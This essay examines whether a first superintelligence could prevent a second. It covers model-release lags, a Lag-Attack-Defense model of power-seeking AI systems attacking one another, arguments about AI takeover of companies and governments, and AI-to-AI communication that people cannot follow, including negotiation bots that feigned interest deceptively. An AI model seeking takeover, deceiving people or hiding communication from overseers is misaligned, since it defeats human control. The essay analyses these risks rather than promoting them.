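According to Grace's summary, the leading project in the historical races that Bostrom examined was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The most cited case is the atomic bomb. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) notes that chemists in Germany discovered fission in 1938 but that the first bomb exploded only in July 1945. Wu argues that such a gap gives competitors time, because they can start from the same scientific knowledge.

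The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the American project and largely copied an American design. It still had to find uranium and build reactors. Similarly, a thief could have a perfect copy of an AI's weights and still have too few chips to run it. But chips, unlike plutonium, are sold all over the world, so four years is probably a poor guide to the thief's delay.

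### Lags between AI models

In Epoch's index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times", but that count includes changes between models from the same company, and OpenAI often overtook itself. Its o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another from April to November 2025, so OpenAI was ahead for about seven months before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead.

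How soon a second superintelligence follows depends more on how long a rival takes to reach the leader's level than on how long the leader stays on top. Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5's score 103 days after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days, by 0.3 points. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact number of days isn't reliable. For the largest American companies, a lag of between zero and a few months seems fair.

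Often it isn't clear who is first. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, although Fable was ahead in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead on a different index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that it beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost. Part of a lead at the top comes from spending more on each answer. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index only at its most expensive setting, and one setting lower the top models were tied at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head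 Gets Dumb*.

The lags are longer for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in the period up to October 2025. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and generously counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an older closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The scores differed by eight points on average, which would be about seven months of progress, since the leading score has risen by 14 points a year.

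Open models may lag closed ones by more than seven months. They tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier.

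On December 3, 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But in November, Tom's Hardware warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and American laboratories had improved their defences against distillation. Since 2023 the Chinese lag has averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index, ranging from four to 14 months.

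Several American companies would probably build a superintelligence before open-weight or Chinese developers did, so figures for open-weight and Chinese models are a poor estimate of when the second one would arrive. They are a better guide to when there would be more than a few. Once a developer publishes the weights of a superintelligence, anyone with enough computers can run a copy and give it goals of their own.

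### How a short lag can become a large gap

How far the follower trails the leader in capability at a given moment depends on the time lag between them and how fast capability grows. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower takes the same path as the leader, the leader is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower. With a lag of four months and a doubling every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every week, the same lag contains about 17 doublings, and the leader is about 130,000 times as capable.

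| Capability doubles every | Gap after a lag of one week | Gap after a lag of seven weeks | Gap after a lag of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| four months | 1.04 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| month | 1.2 times | 3 times | 16 times |
| week | 2 times | 128 times | about 130,000 times |

The second system is within a factor of two of the first only if it trails by no more than one doubling time. In a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, it would have to be only days behind.

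The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same. In the example with r = 2, a rival that starts four months late has half the leader's software quality when it starts. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the rival has finished just over three and is still exactly four months behind, but the leader's software is now more than 100 times as good. Grace reports that Bostrom makes the same point, that a second project may begin its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

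These numbers need some caution because it isn't obvious what it means for capability to double. A system can do twice as much research in a month, but Epoch's index has no natural doubling, and a system with 130,000 times the research capacity might win only slightly more often at a game it already plays well. Growth also stops at some point. If the leader doubles its capability every week for ten weeks and then reaches a ceiling, it ends up about 1,000 times as capable as when it started. A rival on the same path 17 weeks behind has not yet started by then, but it reaches the same ceiling in week 27 and becomes the leader's equal. So a very fast takeoff could still end with two equal superintelligences that reached the ceiling a few months apart, provided that the leader does not use its lead.

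### Six months and 500,000 years

The writer Sam Harris made a much stronger claim in a 2016 TED talk. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so being six months ahead of the competition means being at least 500,000 years ahead. His multiplication is correct. The speed figure goes back to a 1962 essay in which Good expected future components to operate "some million times as fast as a neuron", but Good used it only to suggest that he had overestimated the cost of the machine.

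Fast chips don't necessarily make an AI think fast. The models of 2025 ran on very fast chips, but each copy wrote only about ten words a second, a few times as fast as people talk, because each word took an enormous number of operations. A million copies working for six months could put in 500,000 years of work in total. But if many steps have to wait for earlier ones, they would get less done than a single copy working for 500,000 years.

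Harris's figure also holds only if thinking is the only part of research that takes time. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary research time goes to experiments that faster thought can't shorten. Thinking a million times faster then makes research only about 100 times as fast, and a six-month lead equals about 50 years of ordinary research. If the share is 10 percent, the lead equals about five years. Even 32 seconds of unavoidable waiting in a year's work would halve Harris's 500,000 years. An editor's note at the end of Good's essay already suggested that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

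A lead of 50 years would still be formidable, as it would be for an army from 1990 facing one from 1940. But the lead is that long only over a rival that keeps working at human speed. When the second machine starts, it also thinks a million times as fast as humans. On Harris's own assumptions, the leader has 500,000 years of thought behind it at that moment and the rival has none. Five years later, the totals are 5.5 million and 5 million years. The leader's relative advantage is greatest when the rival starts and shrinks from then on, unless the leader has used it to become faster still or to stop the rival.

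### Would the lags stay this short?

The lags seen in 2026 are between models that people built, relying mostly on human research, and then put on sale. Each of these conditions could change before a superintelligence arrives.

Secrecy makes the existing figures hard to interpret. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch's measurement of its time on top starts with the release. The lag between releases is still about right if every company holds its models back for four months, but if only the leader does, its real lead is four months longer than it looks. The best model in the world may be one that outsiders can't test, such as the internal version of Claude behind the Riemann proof. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence would have more reason than usual to keep its model private, and doing so would slow imitators.

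AI-driven research could also widen a lead. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Grace observes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from outside, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After it, the leader's discoveries come from its own system, and it needn't share them. Policymakers in Washington already seem to count on something like this. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lists recursive self-improvement, export controls and measures against distillation as the obvious ways to extend the American lead over China. If Grace is right, today's short lags come from a period in which companies learn a great deal from one another, so they are weak evidence about what happens once a company's own AI does most of the research.

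The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues the opposite in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size, and it normally sells or leases the technology to make money. A laboratory that sold access to an AI that does excellent research would speed up everyone's research, including its rivals'. If it refused to sell, it would give up the revenue that pays for its next computers.

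Christiano's argument seems right for a takeoff that lasts years, because a company would have time to sell things and its buyers would have time to use them. The argument is much weaker for a takeoff that lasts weeks, because a company can forgo a few weeks' revenue and its rivals could hardly reorganise their research before the takeoff ended.

The American companies stay close together because they share suppliers. They compete for the same chips and engineers, and a new generation of chips helps all of them at about the same time. Losing access to chips can also set a company back. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. A government that controlled the chip supply could delay a rival further without having a better model of its own.

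From the evidence, I would expect an independent rival to take months to follow in a slow takeoff, and perhaps more than a year if the leader kept its system secret and the rival couldn't imitate it. A lag of days is possible, as February 2026 showed, but in a fast takeoff it would take luck. The speed of theft doesn't depend on how good the thief's own research is. A rival six months behind in a slow takeoff could keep doing its own research, but in a fast one, stealing the weights might be the only way to come second while that still mattered.

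## Could the first prevent the second?

A rival that trails by a few months will catch up only if nobody stops it. The first superintelligence, or the people who control it, might try to stop it.

Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage when it gives a project enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. A project with that ability might still be too cautious or too scrupulous to use it. Stopping one rival laboratory takes much less, since ruining its training runs would be enough to stop it for a while. But permanently preventing every other superintelligence, in every country, would require something close to world domination.

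Readers of Grace's guide to Bostrom's book looked for historical examples, and one proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Others objected that European diseases and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, answered that an AI could have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. The reader who proposed the conquests also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by dropping its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. That is doubtful, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. A government would probably not gamble on even odds of supremacy and destruction, but a machine that considered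 only the average outcome might.

Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from his book in which takeoff lasts a year. A project needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which its system drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months after the leader. When the leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

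On this view, the more suddenly the first superintelligence arrives, the easier it should find it to stop a second.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Bostrom's example leaves out how long the leader would need to act on its advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include this time in a simple model of two power-seeking AI systems. They use "takeoff" in a slightly different sense. In their model, it ends when a system is pursuing its goals freely and can plan an attack or a defence, which may be before it is superintelligent. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a system without a defence, and a finished defence repels every attack.

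The model has four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long each system's takeoff lasts.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long a system needs to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after TT + AT, and the follower is safe after LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if

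TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

AT < LT + DT.

Here are some examples in days, counted from the end of the leader's takeoff:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader can strike | Follower is safe | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | day 5 | day 8 | one |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | day 7 | day 6 | two |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | day 7 | day 8 | one |
| 49 | 60 | 5 | day 60 | day 54 | two |

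In the top row the follower is only a day behind and still loses, because a defence takes longer than an attack. With those times, a follower that only defends itself loses however short the lag is. If it attacked instead, it could strike on day 6, before the leader's own defence was ready on day 7. A leader that only defended itself could therefore lose too, which gives it a strong reason to attack on day 5. The lag matters more when defence is quicker than attack. The follower survives in the second row, where it is one day behind, but not in the third, where it is three days behind.

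Based on research on cybersecurity, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attacks probably take less time than defences. Suppose a system has 100 security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. If the defender fixes the flaw it found, there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker found the same one. But a defender who finds and fixes all 100 is safe however hard the attacker looks, so attackers may lose their advantage as both sides put more effort into the search. Two superintelligences could presumably put in enormous effort, so experience with human hackers may be misleading.

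Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the cancelling of takeoff time contradicts Bostrom. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because takeoff speed can still affect the other times. A system that ends takeoff already superintelligent might need only days to attack or defend, while a lag caused by two companies' schedules would still be weeks or months. The lag alone would then be longer than the attack, and the leader would win.

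### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, but a person can still say which of them is likely to be longest. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins. If the attack takes longer than each of them, the result depends on whether the lag and the defence together take longer still. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack and a defence that each take days, and a defence about twice as quick as an attack:

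| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | perhaps |

The four certain cases add up to 0.92, so the probability of a single winner is at least that high. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate. Of the 0.92, 0.90 comes from the belief that the lag is the longest of the three times, so someone who expects an attack to take a year would get a very different number.

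The other method gives each time a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates the chance that LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the times are independent, this difference is normal too, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two cases, here taken to be in days:

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | about 1 |
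| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. With the long lag, the average difference is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days and its standard deviation is √11, or about 3.3 days, so zero is 17 standard deviations away. With the short lag, the average is −12 days and the standard deviation is √19, or about 4.4 days.

Both answers are nearly certain because the standard deviations are so small, but nobody can predict an attack between superintelligences to within a few days. Increasing the standard deviation of the attack time in the second case from three days to 15 raises the probability of a single winner from 0.003 to about 0.22.

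### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model leaves out a good deal, and some of its results change when the missing pieces go back in.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader always attacks and the follower always defends | The leader may hold back if it doubts that it would win, or if failure would cost it a lot |
| The leader can't defend and the follower can't attack | Little: the leader still usually does best by attacking, and a follower that attacks risks losing before it is ready |
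| Each system knows whether it is ahead | Both have more reason to defend, and several survivors become more likely |
| There are only two systems | An attacker has to beat all the others and may face attacks from any of them, so several survivors become more likely |
| Both systems need the same time for each step | Takeoff time no longer cancels |
| The times alone settle who wins | A larger capability gap can raise the leader's chances, so the shape of takeoff matters after all |
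| The systems don't bargain | They might agree to coexist |
| Neither knows what the other has decided | A follower that sees an attack coming has more reason to defend |
| One encounter settles the matter | Unknown: Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave repeated encounters to later work |

Unequal takeoff times could reverse the order. If the leader needs ten weeks to take off, a follower that starts four weeks later but needs only two will finish four weeks ahead. A careful developer might lose its lead this way, because making a system safe may also make it slower or less capable.

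Whether the leader attacks depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose it values winning at 100, a failed attack at 0 and sharing the world with the follower at 60. Attacking is worth 100 times its chance of winning, so it attacks if that chance is above 60 percent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, it attacks however small its chance of winning. But if sharing the world is worth 95, a leader that is 92 percent sure of winning does not attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest building systems whose goals have an upper limit, so that owning everything is worth little more to them than owning a share. They prefer sharing because they think several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, which is a separate dispute.

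Some doubt that bargaining would help much. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may fight if they have reason to misrepresent private information or can't commit themselves to a deal. If the first superintelligence accepted concessions, it would still gain by attacking later, so the second has little reason to offer any. This argument depends on the premise that machines couldn't commit themselves more reliably than governments can.

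The model also leaves out people, which is a more serious gap. The follower is defenceless until it finishes takeoff, but the company building it has security staff, and the company's government may have nuclear weapons. The leader would have to get past them too, which could lengthen an attack from days to months. People might also detect and disable the leader before it could attack anyone, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge.

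### How large a lead would it take?

In a slow takeoff the leader would be only slightly better than its rivals for most of the time, so it is less obvious that it could ever dominate them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it might. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, Kokotajlo thought, there was a chance of 30 percent or more that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world:

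1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo's examples include the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.
3. A project could keep such a lead. Spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more effective, and investors already support AI companies for years without a profit.

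The historical step is weak because an army of 1939 would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts in 1910. Kokotajlo also imagines the lead shrinking to six months and says this would be worth 15 to 150 years, which seems to be an arithmetic error. At 10 to 100 times the old speed of progress, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and it would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

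Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a worse mistake by confusing a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 1,000 a year and needs only about five weeks to catch up. So faster progress shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has by the same factor.

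He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushes both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

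One commenter thought the correction changed only the numbers, since a decisive lead in a slow takeoff was still possible. Kokotajlo disagreed, and he seems to be right. His original argument made such a lead look fairly likely without unusual effort by the leader, but in the corrected version the leader has to produce a large share of all progress by itself. He guessed that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he had no data to support that figure.

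Christiano had long doubted that a company could get so far ahead. In Grace's 2014 discussion, he considered a team that spent a billion dollars a year. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller increase to reach the same size. Christiano also thought that a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to lose its assets to a government than to conquer one. In reply to Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, he added that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, which makes it sound more like a coalition of states than a company.

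But Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He had also accepted in 2014 that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Kokotajlo answered that companies need not fight a government at all. An AI could take over the company that built it, and the company could then take over its government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some foul play. The two disagree mainly about companies in a slow takeoff. If the first superintelligence arrives within weeks, as the speculation has it, it could stop a second even on Christiano's view.

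### Theft and close rivals

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that anyone would get a decisive lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a system may be able to dominate opponents who are 15 steps behind but not those who are one step behind. Military strength may also depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a smarter AI can't produce overnight. A rival with a slightly worse AI and more factories might still be able to defend itself.

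A rival could also steal the leader's model. Security specialists use a five-level scale, where the highest level means an organisation can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that while security remains this weak, a state that falls behind can catch up by stealing the model's weights, provided it is skilled enough to use and improve them.

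Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a lasting lead depended on theft staying rare. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said security experts at major AI companies had told him that the Chinese state had probably already penetrated those companies. This claim is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, but it is what one would expect of companies at level two or three.

Theft would shorten the lag in the model above, perhaps to days, but it might not save the follower. The follower needs time to get the stolen system running on its own computers, and if the leader doubles its capability every week, a two-week delay leaves the copy a quarter as capable as the leader's current system. The follower may have to steal repeatedly, while the leader uses its AI to improve its security. If defence takes longer than attack, even a lag of days is too long. Theft protects the follower much better in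 a slow takeoff, where a two-week-old copy is nearly as good as the leader's current system.

If the leader's system has escaped its makers' control, a stolen copy may not be much of a rival to it. The copy would probably have the same goals as the original, and it might not try to defend the thief.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could put the leader far ahead before anyone could steal or copy its work. They reply that rapid development makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government or company would have the advantage. That is a good argument against a national race to build such systems, but it doesn't show that a second superintelligence would survive, since the escaped AI could have the decisive advantage itself.

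### Governments might act first

Governments could also prevent a second superintelligence, before any AI was able to. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If the threat worked, nobody would build even a first superintelligence.

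Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay a rival, but not permanently. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to train the same systems without huge data centres, so there will be no obvious target to bomb. Better security could also make sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

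In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races for superintelligence risks losing to its rival, provoking a war or losing control of the AI. They are unsure whether a state would start a preventive war. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. But states that feared a decisive shift in power have started such wars before, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Before attacking, a government would have to notice the explosion, believe in it and agree on a response, and if the takeoff lasted only a few weeks, it would probably act too late.

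Fear of a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if no one can gain one. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. A government that doubted this might be quick to fire its missiles in a crisis for fear of losing them. Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon about a superintelligence's limits, and they compare the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

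An agreement would be a safer form of prevention. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the United States and China would make their AI research extremely transparent so that neither has to race. Inspection would eventually run into the same problem as bombing, because better algorithms would let smaller groups build a superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

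An aligned superintelligence might be the only thing capable of finding unauthorised AI projects. In 2019 Kokotajlo suggested that a project with a decisive advantage could decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on them. The first superintelligence would then prevent the second on people's behalf, an arrangement close to the single oracle under United Nations control that Good wanted in 1962.

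## What machines could say to each other that people could not follow

If nobody stops the second superintelligence, it can exchange information with the first. People might be unable to follow because the exchange is too fast, is in a code they can't read, or has content beyond their understanding. Someone who overhears two Hungarian physicists talking quickly about quantum fields may have all three problems. A slowed-down recording and an interpreter would help with the speed and the language, but the listener would still need to know some physics.

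People who could not follow an exchange about physics could learn to do so with a few years of study. The most serious speculation is that two superintelligences could exchange ideas that people would not understand even if the exchange were slowed down, translated and studied for years. Machines already use fast links and strange codes, but this is not evidence that such ideas exist.

### Speed

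People convey about 39 bits a second when they speak, whatever their language, as Coupé, Oh and colleagues found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019). One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied the number of syllables a second by the information in each syllable. Spanish speakers produce syllables quickly, but each carries less information than a Vietnamese syllable. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the team rated a syllable as more informative if it was harder to predict from the one before. A listener who remembers the whole conversation can predict syllables better, so the true rate is probably lower.

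Speakers produce about two three-syllable words a second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on speech and working memory. At about 20 bits a word, that is 40 bits a second. A copy of a 2025 language model that writes ten words a second sends about 200 bits a second, five times as much. Most people read about four words a second, so a reader would need two and a half times as long as the model took to write.

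Links between chips are far faster. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went on sale in late 2024, can send about 7.2 trillion bits a second to its neighbours, and a rack contains 72 of them. Fredkin guessed that in the time it takes a visitor to knock and ask a question, Sam would say more to George than all the people who have ever lived have said. By a common estimate, there have been about 117 billion of them. If they spoke 16,000 words a day for an average of 25 years each, they said about 1.7 × 10^19 words, or 3.4 × 10^20 bits at 20 bits a word. The visitor needs about two seconds, so Sam would have to send about 1.7 × 10^20 bits a second.

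| Channel | Bits a second | Compared with speech | Time to send every word ever spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person speaking | 39 | 1 | about 280 billion years |
| One copy of a 2025 model, writing | 200 | 5 times | about 54 billion years |
| A ten-gigabit connection | 10 billion | 260 million times | about 1,100 years |
| One Blackwell chip | 7.2 trillion | 180 billion times | about 18 months |
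| A rack of 72 Blackwell chips | 520 trillion | 13 trillion times | about 8 days |

Sam and George would need the combined links of about 330,000 racks to do it in two seconds. Fredkin was too optimistic for this hardware, but eight days is surprisingly close for a guess from the 1970s. He also seems to be right that the machines would benefit from being next to each other, since the exchange would take centuries over an ordinary long-distance connection.

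However, Sam can only send what Sam has already worked out. Ten million copies of a 2025 model, each writing ten words a second, would need about 5,400 years to compose that many words. Thinking speed therefore limits such a conversation, not the link's bandwidth, unless Sam only sends stored data, which hardly counts as talking.

Played back slowly, the record would also be too long for people to read in full. Those ten million copies would write six billion words a minute, and one person reading day and night would need about 45 years to read a single minute's output. Even if every word were plain English, people would have to search the record, read samples, or ask another AI system what was in it.

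### Sharing weights

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that identical digital models can share knowledge without talking. A company could make a thousand copies of a model and train each one on different material. Each copy calculates how its weights should change. The company then averages the changes and applies the average to every copy, so each copy learns from the material given to all the others. Companies already train large models this way, on many chips at once.

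People can't copy what they have learned into someone else's brain. Learning French changes the connections in one brain, and those changes would be useless in another brain with different connections. A French speaker has to teach the language by talking, at 39 bits a second or less. Changes to a trillion model weights come to about 16 trillion bits. A Blackwell chip could send them in a little over two seconds, while speech would take about 13,000 years.

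Hinton's argument applies only to models that start out identical. If two companies train their models separately, the millionth weight in one doesn't correspond to the millionth weight in the other, so averaging the weights would produce a useless model. A superintelligence could pool knowledge with its own copies by averaging weights, but two superintelligences from rival laboratories would have to teach each other, as people do, though much faster.

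### Codes that nobody designed

Suppose an AI agent sees one of three objects and sends one of three meaningless symbols to a partner, who has to pick the right object for both to get a reward. At first they guess. But after each success, reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes both agents more likely to use that symbol in the same way again, and eventually they settle on a code. Six different codes would work perfectly and earn the same reward. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are about 3.6 million such codes. So if the symbols were human words, it would be a coincidence if the agents used them with their usual meanings, unless something in the training rewarded that.

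In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI found that agents developed their own codes when they had to coordinate on tasks, as Kahn recounts in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026). Ryan Lowe, then an intern at OpenAI, called this a "very general phenomenon" in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), and added that the codes are very simple because the tasks are simple.

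In the famous case from Facebook, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (June 2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to divide up books, hats and balls. Each program had private values for the items, which added up to ten points, and both scored zero if they reported different deals. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then improved by practising against another program. When both programs kept learning, they drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze one and regularly retrained the other on the human negotiations.

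A few weeks later, newspapers discovered an exchange in which one program kept repeating "to me" and the other answered "i can i i i everything else". The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut the robots down after they invented their own language, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". But Facebook had not stopped the research out of fear. According to Kahn, the researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the training. The Register instead attributes the change to a software bug.

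It isn't clear that the programs had invented much of a language. Kahn reads the strange sentence as an offer ("I'll have three, and you have everything else") and thinks the code was efficient. But the sentence is no shorter than the same offer in ordinary English. To find out what the repetitions meant, someone would have to change the number of them and see whether the other program reacted differently.

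Perhaps more disturbing, some of the programs used plain English to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could give it up later as a concession. Anyone could read those messages and still be wrong about what the program was trying to get.

Kahn, who interviewed one of the Facebook researchers, Dhruv Batra, thinks private codes would quite likely appear if future agents learned mainly by reinforcement and had to cooperate with similar agents. This seems right, since agents need so little to develop such codes. People can decipher a simple code by sending the symbols one at a time and watching what the receiving agent does. This method could be very slow for a code with thousands of symbols whose meanings depend on context.

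At a London hackathon in 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking by telephone. When one said that it was an AI agent, the two switched from English to electronic chirps, which the developers called GibberLink. The video spread widely. The agents switched because the developers had told them to do so if they believed that the other was also an AI, as ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* explains. In a question-and-answer post copied in *Gibberlink*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Starkov adds that dial-up modems used similar methods in the 1980s. Although the chirps may seem like a secret language, the same thread links to a free website that decodes them.

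The chirps carry ordinary text at about the speed people talk. The sound library that produces them, *ggwave*, sends 8 to 16 bytes a second, according to its PyPI page. That is 64 to 128 bits, two or three times as many as speech carries, but each letter takes up a whole byte, so the agents exchanged about one and a half to three words a second. Luke Harries of ElevenLabs, which makes the voice software, called the method 80 percent more efficient. Most of any saving presumably comes from not having to generate a human voice.

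### Messages without words

Language models normally communicate by writing text. A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. To write, the model turns these numbers into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, picks a token, and repeats. A second model then has to build its own internal state from the text. In latent communication, the first model sends its numbers directly to the second instead of writing.

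*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such methods, compares about 15 bits in a token with a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits in a single internal state. This comparison overstates the difference, because a state can hold much less information than its raw capacity. A model computes its state from what it has read, so after 1,000 tokens, the state can't hold more than about 15,000 bits about them. The main advantage of sending the state is that it includes information a single word leaves out, such as how close the model came to choosing a different word. Sending it also saves the second model from repeating work.

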